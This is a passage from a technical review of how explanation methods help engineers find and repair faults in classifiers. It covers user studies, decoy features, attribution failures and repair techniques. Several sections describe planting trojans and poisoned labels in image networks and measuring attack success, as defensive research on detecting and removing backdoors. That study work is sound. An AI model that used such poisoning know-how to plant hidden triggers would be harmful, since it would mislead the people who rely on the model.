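|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | an ideal reasoner with the features, against one who knows only how common the disease is | 90% − 50% = 40 points |
| Human-complementary | an ideal reasoner with the features and the doctors' unaided decisions, against one with only those decisions | 90% − 70% = 20 points |
| Behavioural | doctors with the explanation, against doctors without it | 75% − 70% = 5 points |

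The first two values show how much improvement is possible, and the third shows how much of it people achieve. The behavioural value can be negative because, although an ideal reasoner can always ignore a signal, people may misinterpret it or give it too much weight (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026).

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two earlier experiments. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the second experiment, people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews, and the explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. These explanations added little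 information to what people's unaided decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot without explanations. No explanation method can add much if engineers already find the fault from predictions alone.

They also describe debugging as a decision problem. The state is the set of test labels, the action is the repaired model, and the utility is its test performance. The signals are the test inputs, the original model's predictions and the explanations. The behavioural value then equals $U(E)$.

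The theoretic value is less informative here because the ideal reasoner knows how inputs and labels are related, and the action is a complete rule for classifying inputs. The reasoner could therefore write the best possible classifier before seeing any signal. If the test cases are independent of one another, the signals would add nothing, however bad the original model was. To measure how much an explanation could reveal about a fault, an evaluator should make the fault itself the unknown state.

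### What an ideal reasoner gains

Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation $Z$ adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the features $X$ and the prediction $\hat Y$:

$$R_{X, \hat Y, Z} = R_{X, \hat Y}$$

The explanation is defined as a function of the features and the prediction, $Z = \mathcal{E}(\hat Y, X)$. A reasoner who has both could work out the explanation unaided, so seeing it cannot change any of their beliefs. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for a reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

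In this setting, therefore, explanations can help only because real users have limits. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited user. The first gets only an imprecise version of the information in the features, like a doctor with no time to read 500 laboratory values, and an explanation can make the relevant part easier to use. The second holds the right beliefs but makes mistakes in choosing an action, and an explanation can help this user judge when the model's prediction is correct. A user who knows nothing about how features, predictions and outcomes are related benefits only if the explanation contains the answer directly, for instance by including the probability that the prediction is correct.

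### When the debugger does not know the model

The proposition does not apply to every debugger. One classifier might report disease whenever an X-ray has the watermark, and another whenever it has the shadow on the lung. Both give the same prediction for an X-ray with both features. An engineer who has only that X-ray and the prediction cannot tell which classifier produced it, even with perfect reasoning. A faithful attribution would identify the classifier, because it would give all the credit to the watermark for the first and to the shadow for the second.

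This is possible because an attribution also depends on the model $f$, so $Z = \mathcal{E}(f, X)$. Guo and colleagues leave $f$ out of their definition, which is harmless when the reasoner knows how the model works. If $f$ is uncertain, the reasoner can no longer calculate $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat Y$, and the proof fails. This happens in their own auditing example, where the unknown state is a model trained on biased data and the researcher has to name the bias.

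One test of a simple version of this audit used two language models, only one of which was trained on toxic comments. A third language model, Qwen3-14B, judged which of the two had produced a text, using explanations of the internal features that were most active. Explaining five features raised its accuracy by 4 points, but explaining only one did not raise it. Because the judge was a language model, the result is weak evidence about human auditors.

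Stronger evidence comes from research on copying models. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out that one gradient reveals every weight of a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$, while recovering the weights from predictions alone takes as many well-chosen inputs as there are features. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, about $h \log h$ gradient queries are enough to copy a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $d$ input features, while predictions require on the order of $dh$ queries. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which it took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries to produce a copy with 95% accuracy. Someone still has to find the faults that the copy shares with the original model.

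Predictions can replace gradients if the user can try enough new inputs. Milli and colleagues adapt their algorithm to use only predictions by approximating each gradient from small changes to the features. In the X-ray example, the engineer could erase the watermark and run the classifier again. The explanation then saves queries but provides no information that the engineer could not have found out. Similarly, an explanation adds no information for an engineer who has all the model's weights, because an ideal reasoner could compute any attribution from them.

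An evaluator needs to say whether the control group may run the classifier on new inputs, and how often. A method may look very useful if the control group has only a fixed list of predictions, but much less useful if the group can edit images freely and test the classifier on them.

### Four kinds of debugging task

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, found four kinds of task in earlier research.

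| Task | What people do | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | study a faulty model's predictions and explanations | whether they find the wrong reasons behind its decisions, and whether they would trust it |
| Compare models | choose between a faulty model and a sound one with similar validation performance | how often they choose the sound one |
| Identify and improve | find the fault and suggest changes | rise in test performance after the changes |
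| Data contamination | look for training examples that the evaluator has corrupted | share of corrupted examples found, and gain from correcting them |

The first task includes a control group that sees only the predictions, so it can show whether explanations help people notice a fault. But people may notice a fault without knowing how to fix it. In the second task, someone who guesses is right half the time. A person can also prefer the sound model without being able to say what is wrong with the other.

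The third task is closest to the definition of usefulness, since people may remove input features or mark parts of an explanation as wrong before the model is retrained. However, Idahl and colleagues describe the measure as the difference between performance before and after debugging. In the invented example, that would give method P 18 points instead of 8. A control group that attempts the same repairs using only the model's predictions would correct this.

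The fourth task suits methods that explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. In one experiment, the evaluators flipped 10% of the training labels, and the explanations helped to find the flipped ones. Someone who checks a random fifth of the examples without explanations will find about a fifth of the flipped labels, so the control group should check as many examples as the group with explanations.

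### Effectiveness and efficiency

Effectiveness is how much a repair improves the classifier, and efficiency is how much time and effort the repair takes. An explanation may be valuable only because it makes the repair more efficient. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives an early example, EluciDebug, whose explanations helped users adapt a classifier to their needs more quickly.

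Idahl and colleagues argue that most evaluations ignore efficiency by showing people only cases where the fault is visible. To illustrate this, they removed all negative reviews containing the word "movie" from a dataset of film reviews, so that the word became a spurious sign of a positive review. A classifier trained on the remaining reviews correctly classified only 47.5% of test reviews containing the word. The fault was easy to see in explanations of those reviews, but fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected, and explanations of the others did not show it.

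An engineer who inspects 20 randomly chosen reviews therefore has at most a 49% chance of seeing an affected one. A 95% chance requires about 90 reviews. At a minute each, these would take an hour and a half of a two-hour limit, and the engineer would still have to recognise the fault and repair it. An experiment that shows only affected reviews leaves out this search.

The measurable gain is also limited when the fault is rare. If 3.3% of the test reviews contained the word, a perfect repair would raise accuracy on those reviews by 52.5 points but overall accuracy by no more than 1.7 points. The evaluator should decide in advance which figure matters for the intended use.

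Better selection of cases can shorten the search. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm that picks a small set of cases whose explanations cover the most important features. Another approach groups similar explanations so that an engineer can inspect a few from each group. The budget should include the time to compute all these explanations. For a fair comparison, the control group's cases should also be selected sensibly, for example to cover different kinds of inputs and predictions. If they are random, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the selection.

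## Testing whether an explanation reveals a fault

To test whether explanations reveal a fault, an evaluator needs a fault that the evaluator knows about and the participants do not. The test has four steps:

1. Plant a fault in the training data and train a classifier on them. Train a sound classifier on the original data.
2. Check that the faulty classifier adopted the fault and the sound one did not.
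3. Randomly assign people to see a classifier's predictions with or without explanations, and don't mention the fault.
4. Ask them whether they would use the classifier and what is wrong with it, then compare the groups.

The sound classifier is necessary because explanations may simply make people more suspicious. Let $H$ be the share of people who reject the faulty classifier and $F$ the share who reject the sound one, with subscript $E$ for people who see explanations and 0 for those who don't. The benefit of the explanations is

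$$(H_E - F_E) - (H_0 - F_0)$$

Suppose explanations raise the share of people who reject the faulty classifier from 40% to 70%, but also raise the share who reject the sound one from 20% to 50%. The benefit is zero, because people became stricter but no better at telling the two apart.

### Designing the fault

Idahl and colleagues describe a planted fault, or decoy, by three numbers. If $X$ is the dataset and $X^d$ the cases that contain the decoy $d$, these are

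$$a_d = |X^d|, \qquad p_d = \frac{\max_c \, |\{x \in X^d : y = c\}|}{a_d}, \qquad c_d = \frac{a_d}{|X|}$$

Applicability, $a_d$, is the number of cases that contain the decoy. Productivity, $p_d$, is the share of those cases that have the most common label among them. Coverage, $c_d$, is the share of the dataset that contains the decoy. With two equally common classes, a productivity of ½ means that the decoy doesn't help predict the label, and 1 means that every case with the decoy has the same label.

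Idahl and colleagues made the word "movie" a decoy by deleting the negative reviews that contained it, which gave it a productivity of 1. Its coverage was below 3.3%, but that was enough to mislead their classifier. Accidental faults can also have high productivity. In a collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, Ribeiro and colleagues found the header word "Posting" in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

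A good decoy is hard to spot without an explanation. An earlier decoy consisted of the word "text" inserted at random positions in positive reviews and "video" in negative ones. Readers notice the broken grammar after a few sentences, whereas creating a decoy by deleting whole reviews leaves the remaining ones intact. The decoy must also be simpler to learn than the intended task, or predict the label much better.

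Idahl and colleagues add that coverage has to be reasonably high, but the number of affected cases may matter more. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, which make a network return a chosen wrong class whenever a trigger is present. For the patch trojans, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley, into one in every 3,000 ImageNet photographs and changed the label. Each patch appeared in at most about 430 training images, but the four patches then worked on 92% to 98% of the validation images they were meant for. Triggers that occur naturally in photographs, such as forks, worked only 31% to 43% of the time, even though about one in 1,500 images had a changed label.

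It is therefore important to measure whether the classifier adopted the decoy. Overall accuracy is too blunt for this, since a decoy in 3% of cases can hardly move it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a spurious score. They add the spurious feature to inputs that the classifier does not assign to the associated class $j$, and count how often the prediction changes to $j$:

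$$\text{Spurious score} = P\big(\text{prediction for } x \text{ with the feature} = j \;\big|\; \text{prediction for } x \ne j\big)$$

In this experiment, a classifier counts as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1 for every class and feature tested. The fork trojan would fall in between. If an explanation of a photograph with a fork does not highlight the fork, the classifier may not have used the fork for that prediction.

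### Finding the cases worth explaining

Inspecting random cases is even less practical for the patch trojans than for the "movie" decoy. An engineer would have to inspect about 9,000 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing a patch that occurs in one of every 3,000.

One remedy is to explain many cases automatically and show people a well-chosen few. Ribeiro and colleagues' selection algorithm, submodular pick, starts from a table $W$ in which $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s attribution in case $i$. It calculates an importance $I_j$ for each feature, and a value for each set $V$ of cases:

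$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad \text{value}(V) = \sum_{j \text{ used in } V} I_j$$

The algorithm keeps adding the case that raises the value most. A feature counts only once, so a second case with the same important words adds nothing. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

Suppose "movie" appears in 33 of 1,000 reviews, with an attribution of 1 in each. Its importance is $\sqrt{33}$, or 5.7, compared with 1 for a word with the same attribution in only one review. The algorithm will probably choose a review with "movie" early, unless many other words are important in even more reviews. But like any average of local scores, this measure of importance requires each feature to mean the same thing in every case, so Ribeiro and colleagues left selecting images for future work.

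Clustering heatmaps can help reveal a fault in an image classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, and inspect the groups. They applied this to a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, and found four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and similar surroundings in another. In the other two groups, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, they highlighted a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

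Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so a second discovery is better evidence that clustering is useful. For a neural network trained on the same collection, the aeroplane heatmaps fell into clearly separate groups. One group showed the network using the borders of the image. The network accepts only square inputs, so software pads the edges, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the network's use of the padding when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

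Nobody planted this fault, so it is a more convincing example of discovery than a decoy. However, it is a single case reported by the method's developers, without a comparison group. Clustering the images themselves might also have separated aeroplanes with plain blue borders from the rest. The separate groups for portrait and landscape tags suggest that the method depends on where a feature appears, so it may struggle with a tag whose position varies.

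### Whether people notice

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people notice a fault. The first used two classifiers of posts about Christianity or atheism:

| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on websites about the same topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Posts with many misleading features removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

An engineer who relied on test accuracy would choose the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations of both classifiers side by side, for at most six documents, with at most six words per explanation. They tested LIME and a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. For each method, they chose documents either by submodular pick or at random, with 100 people per combination. People were good at identifying the better classifier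 in all four combinations. LIME did better than the simpler method, and submodular pick greatly improved on random selection.

The experiment had no group that saw only the documents and predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overlooked the problems in the newsgroup data even after examining many mistakes, so such a group might have done badly. The task was easier than ordinary debugging, because participants knew that one classifier was better and could compare the two.

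The second experiment used a classifier that labeled an animal a wolf whenever the picture contained snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten predictions without explanations, then the same ten with LIME explanations.

| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

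A rise from 12 to 25 students is large for such a small experiment, but everyone answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. A control group that answered twice without explanations would have shown how much. The pictures were also unusually informative, because two of the ten showed the fault directly (a husky in snow and a wolf without it). Twelve students had already named the snow from these predictions alone.

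A larger experiment, with a wider range of faults, gave a less encouraging result. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

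| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the classifier that relied on the background, most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected. Some recommended it anyway, and with Integrated Gradients the median recommendation was the same as for the sound classifier. Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They did so for the same reason when the researchers had reset some of the network's weights or tested it on breeds missing from its training data.

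These ratings compare attribution methods and faults, but they do not show how the same people would have rated the classifiers without any maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may also have relied on the predictions because they knew about dogs. A tester looking at unfamiliar X-rays could not recognise a wrong diagnosis so easily. Idahl and colleagues point out that ordinary performance measures are enough to reveal faults that make predictions wrong. Explanations add more when a classifier's predictions are correct but made for the wrong reason.

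### Which faults leave a trace

People cannot use an explanation to find a fault that it doesn't show. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps directly, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| All birds on a sky background, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Maps from 15 methods had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98 to a mask of the background |
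| 10% of the training labels flipped | Maps for an example were similar whether its training label was right or wrong (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Upper layers of the network reset to random weights | Maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed |
| Inputs from a different dataset | Maps often looked like those of a network trained on such inputs, but ranked the pixels differently |

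The network with the background fault was 97% accurate on backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned to use the decoy. But the high similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because the mask was weighted by each method's own attributions for a background without an animal. When the attributions were compared with a plain mask of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. Those two had done far better than random on ROAR, the test that removes pixels and retrains the network.

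The explanations may have been faithful despite the result for wrong labels. A network may use a dog's ears to classify a photograph whether someone labelled it "dog" or "bird". An attribution shows which pixels matter to the output, and those pixels may contain no sign that the label is wrong.

Visual inspection was particularly misleading when the inputs came from a different dataset than the training data. Given pictures of clothing, a network trained on handwritten digits produced gradient maps with a similarity of 0.70 to those from a network trained on clothing, although the rank correlation of the pixels was only 0.001. An engineer comparing the maps by eye could easily conclude that the two networks used the same features.

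Faults spread over a large area also seem harder to see. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The attribution methods often highlighted the tag and stripes but were poor at revealing the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

### Confirming a suspected fault

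An engineer who already suspects a hospital tag can inspect X-rays that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining the output class associated with the tag, since attributions for another class may miss it. But attribution maps can highlight the tag even if the classifier ignores it. The table shows how similar the maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

| Images | Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
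|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the classifier that ignored the tag than for the one that used it. The other methods distinguished only slightly between the two classifiers. An engineer who saw a highlighted tag could therefore waste time removing a feature that had no effect.

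Guided Backpropagation's high scores may have little to do with the classifier. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, and a printed tag has sharp edges. Casper and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector on images containing a patch trigger. They measured how well each map correlated with the area the patch covered, and most methods struggled to beat the edge detector. The test was favourable to the attribution methods because every image contained the trigger. An evaluator who compares attribution maps only with random noise would miss this problem.

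Changing the input confirms a fault much better. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while a neural network's barely changed. They then added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, and the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had suggested testing the tag, and the edited pictures showed that the classifier used it.

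### Looking for an unknown fault

The 2022 study also tested whether people do better when they know what to look for. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Some had been told about possible spurious features. A control group saw only predictions, and the others saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, the only feature attribution method of the three; TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes; or influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction.

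| Information shown | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to conclusively reject a faulty classifier, and that only TCAV did so for warned participants. That is true if rejection means a median below 3, but SmoothGrad did lower unwarned participants' ratings of the faulty classifier. Those who saw only predictions gave both classifiers a 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty one a 3. The difference was statistically significant and suggests that the maps gave people some reason for doubt. Influence functions lowered the ratings of both classifiers equally, which looks more like general suspicion.

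A median rating on a five-point scale is coarse and doesn't show whether people identified the right fault. Lowering a rating from "probably" to "unsure" helps an engineer only if it leads to further investigation.

The study also compared maps from faulty and sound classifiers on images without the planted feature, which may be the only images an engineer has when the fault is unknown. On hand X-rays without the tag, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The researchers class this as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has no sound classifier to compare against, and would not suspect a missing hospital tag from an unusual map of a hand.

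*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features after all. It proposes a score that can be compared across types of explanation. Such a score cannot replace a blinded experiment, because people may be unable to tell a faulty classifier from a sound one even when the explanation contains enough information to do so.

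An attribution map may be unable to show a spurious feature that is missing from the image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, illustrate this with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the training images of sheep but not to the test images. The network learned to rely on the square and often mistook test images of sheep for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the cause.

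Their alternative looks for the cause in the training images. For each training image, it calculates how training on that image would change the network's weights $\theta$, and compares this with the change that would help on the test image:

$$S = \cos\big( \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}, \; \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}} \big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on each image, the quantity that training reduces. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image shows which part of that image matters. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. When Bacha and George put the square in a larger share of the training images, its importance in the maps increased. This is promising evidence that the method can find a fault even when the test image lacks the faulty feature, but the researchers already knew about the square and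 did not test whether other people would notice it.

Feature synthesis methods construct an image or patch that makes the network return a chosen class, and a person then tries to recognise what it depicts. They don't need an image that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods on their 12 trojans and found that they did better than attribution methods despite having less information, but still left much room for improvement. The best of the seven adjusts the internal representation of an image generator until the resulting patch reliably fools the network. However, Casper and colleagues aimed the methods at the class that each trojan produced. An engineer who did not know that class might have to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

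For text, language models can suggest possible faults without using attributions at all. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a procedure that combines automatic discovery with a test of whether the classifier uses each feature:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
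2. Software keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. Software checks whether the classifier favours that label when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and a second language model checks the edit.
5. Software measures the change in the probability of the associated label, $\Delta p = p(\text{edited text}) - p(\text{original text})$. A significant drop counts as evidence that the classifier uses the pattern.

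The method was applied to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Of ten patterns found in the data, nine passed the final test for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern that failed for both was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction label by ten, yet neither classifier appeared to rely on it. An engineer who looked only at the data would have reported a fault that these classifiers did not have.

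The patterns included word overlap and negation, which earlier researchers had identified as shortcuts in this dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts each model uses. That makes the results easier to check, but both models are several years old and much smaller than current language models. The training data of the language model that suggested the patterns may also have included descriptions of these shortcuts, so the results are weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

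Removing a pattern can also change other properties of a sentence, although 94 of 100 edited texts kept the correct label in an audit. When several patterns occur together, the procedure usually removes them all, so the measured effect may exaggerate the contribution of each. The procedure also can't find faults that are hard to express as a simple rule, such as a dependence on topic or writing style.

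The "movie" decoy would be easy to express as a rule, but step 3 needs negative training reviews that contain the word, and Idahl and colleagues had deleted all of them. The engineer would have to write new ones, or skip that step and go straight to the edits.

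## Testing whether an explanation leads to a better classifier

An engineer who has confirmed that a classifier relies on a watermark still has to stop it from doing so. In some methods, a person reads the explanation and decides what to change. In others, the training software uses the attributions in its calculations, and nobody needs to look at them.

| Repair | What the explanation supplies | What a person supplies |
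|---|---|---|
| Delete features and retrain | the features the classifier uses | a decision on which to delete |
| Switch off internal features | words that describe each internal feature | a decision on which to switch off |
| Penalise attributions during training | a quantity for training to reduce | a mask that marks the irrelevant features |
| Add counterexamples | the features used for one prediction | marks on those that are irrelevant |
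| Edit the weights | the layer to edit | a pair of inputs, with and without the fault |

In every row, a person also contributes knowledge, and most of the repairs involve further training, so a better classifier doesn't prove that the explanation helped.

### Deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which was only 57.3% accurate on websites about the same topics. Each worker saw ten posts with LIME explanations of ten words each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The workers had no training in machine learning and never saw the websites. The experiment had three rounds:

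1. Ten workers marked words for the original classifier. The researchers deleted each worker's words and retrained, which gave 10 classifiers.
2. Five workers examined each of these, which gave 50 classifiers.
3. Five workers examined each of those, which gave 250.

Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so all three took just under 11 minutes. Over the three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words when submodular pick, the algorithm that looks for varied explanations, chose the posts, and 157 when the posts were chosen at random. Accuracy on the websites improved in both cases, but more with submodular pick. The paper shows the accuracy after each round only on a graph. For comparison, the classifier that the researchers had cleaned by hand reached 69.0%.

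The workers largely agreed. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68. This suggests that the bad words were easy to recognise once someone saw them, but it doesn't show that people needed LIME to find them. Every worker had LIME explanations, so the experiment only compares two ways of choosing posts. A control group could have spent the same 11 minutes on a list of the words most strongly associated with each class in the training data. "Posting", which occurred almost only in posts about atheism, would probably have been near the top.

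The 250 classifiers are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since all of them descend from the decisions of the first ten workers.

### Switching off part of the network

Deleting a word works because the word is the same feature in every text. A neural network also builds internal features, which combine many words, and FIND (2020) lets people switch these off. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, FIND applies LRP to all the training examples to find the words and phrases that best characterise each internal feature, then displays them as a word cloud. If a spam filter has an internal feature that responds mainly to "love", the user can disable it, and a fixed constraint then keeps the network from using it.

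The word clouds give the user an overview that explanations of single predictions lack. But an internal feature may respond to both useful and misleading words, and disabling it removes its response to both. To test whether the word clouds helped, an evaluator could compare the user's choices with disabling the same number of internal features at random, or with disabling each one in turn and keeping the changes that improve accuracy on suitable validation data, which requires no explanations.

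### Penalising attributions during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a more direct use of attributions in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person marks the irrelevant features of each training example, and training reduces the classifier's gradient for those features. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write the quantity to be minimised as

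$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \, \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x) \big\|^2 + \beta \, \|\theta\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the label $y$. The second term multiplies the gradient entry by entry ($\odot$) by a mask $m$, which is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 for a relevant one. The third term, weight decay, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the last two terms.

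A linear classifier shows what the penalty can do. Let

$$f = w_1 \times \text{shadow} + w_2 \times \text{watermark}$$

and suppose that the lung shadow and the watermark always occur together in the training data. The output should be 1 when both are present, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. With weight decay alone, training settles on (½, ½). The gradient of this classifier is $(w_1, w_2)$, so masking the watermark adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss. With $\lambda = 8\beta$, the best weights that fit the data are 0.9 for the shadow and 0.1 for the watermark. The labels could never have separated the two features. The mask can, but it comes from a person, and the gradient is only the means of applying it.

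Penalizing the gradient can fail to stop a neural network from using a feature. In the one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, so the penalty is zero too. If that feature is the brightness of a watermark, the classifier can keep using it.

Ghitu and colleagues propose a penalty called R⁴ to deal with this. It covers a region around each training example by looking for the largest gradient over small changes $\xi$ to the masked features:

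$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

In the flat example, a change of more than 1 reaches the slope. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R⁴ tries random changes, Adv-R⁴ searches for the worst one, and Cert-R⁴ calculates an upper bound.

The paper presents these approximations inconsistently, because its formulas for all three measure how much the gradient *changes* within the region, not how large it is. A linear classifier that relied entirely on the watermark would incur no penalty, since its gradient is constant. This may only be a notation error, because all three versions reduced reliance on planted features in the experiments.

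### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI, from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, changes the training data instead of the loss:

1. The software picks an example and shows the user the classifier's prediction with a LIME explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation contains irrelevant features, the user marks them.
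4. The software makes a few copies of the example in which it randomises or replaces the marked features, and gives the copies the same label.
5. It adds the copies to the training data, retrains the classifier and continues with another example.

If two copies differ only in the watermark and have the same label, the watermark cannot help to classify them. The repair needs no gradients, so it works with any classifier. However, the user can mark only features that appear in the explanation, so if LIME misses the watermark, CAIPI generates no counterexamples for it.

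Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing. They put a small patch in a random corner of each picture, whose shade revealed the class in the training data but not in the test data. A network trained on these pictures was 48% accurate. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%. With more counterexamples, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty.

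These figures are good evidence that counterexamples can repair a classifier, but they are no evidence that LIME helps to do so. The researchers knew where the patches were and randomised those pixels directly, which anyone with the same knowledge could have done without an explanation.

In another experiment, the effect of a user's corrections depended on the kind of classifier. Teso and Kersting used tiny coloured images in which two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, always gave the same answer, and they simulated a user whose corrections favoured one rule. The corrections barely changed a support vector machine that tends to spread its weights over many features, but a version that tends to use a few large weights moved clearly towards the favoured rule. Someone who tested only the first version might have blamed the explanations for a limitation of the classifier.

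### Editing the trained network

Some repairs avoid most of the computation needed to retrain a large network. ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation) adds a module inside the network to block the signal from a known artefact. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the network's existing weights, using Integrated Gradients to choose where.

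They start with an image that contains the fault, such as a trojan's trigger, and a cleaned copy. Integrated Gradients normally needs an artificial baseline, but here the faulty image is the baseline and the clean one is the input. The attributions therefore describe the change in output when the trigger disappears. They can be computed for every layer, and because of completeness they add up to the same total in each. After adjusting them for the direction in which an edit would change the weights, the software picks the layer with the largest score. It then edits that layer so that the faulty image produces the same activity as the clean one:

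$$W' = W + \Lambda \, (C^{-1} k^*)^\top$$

Here $W$ holds the layer's weights, and $k^*$ is the activity that the faulty image produces at the layer's input. The matrix $C$ summarises the activity from other inputs, which limits the damage to what the network has already learned. The software solves for $\Lambda$, then repeats the whole process until the two images give nearly the same output or accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

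The table shows results for a trojan in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how often the network assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

| Repair | Cleaned images used | Overall accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.7% | 99.9% |
| Retrain the last convolutional layer | 1 | 90.8% | 73.1% |
| Retrain the last convolutional layer | 20 | 91.6% | 13.2% |
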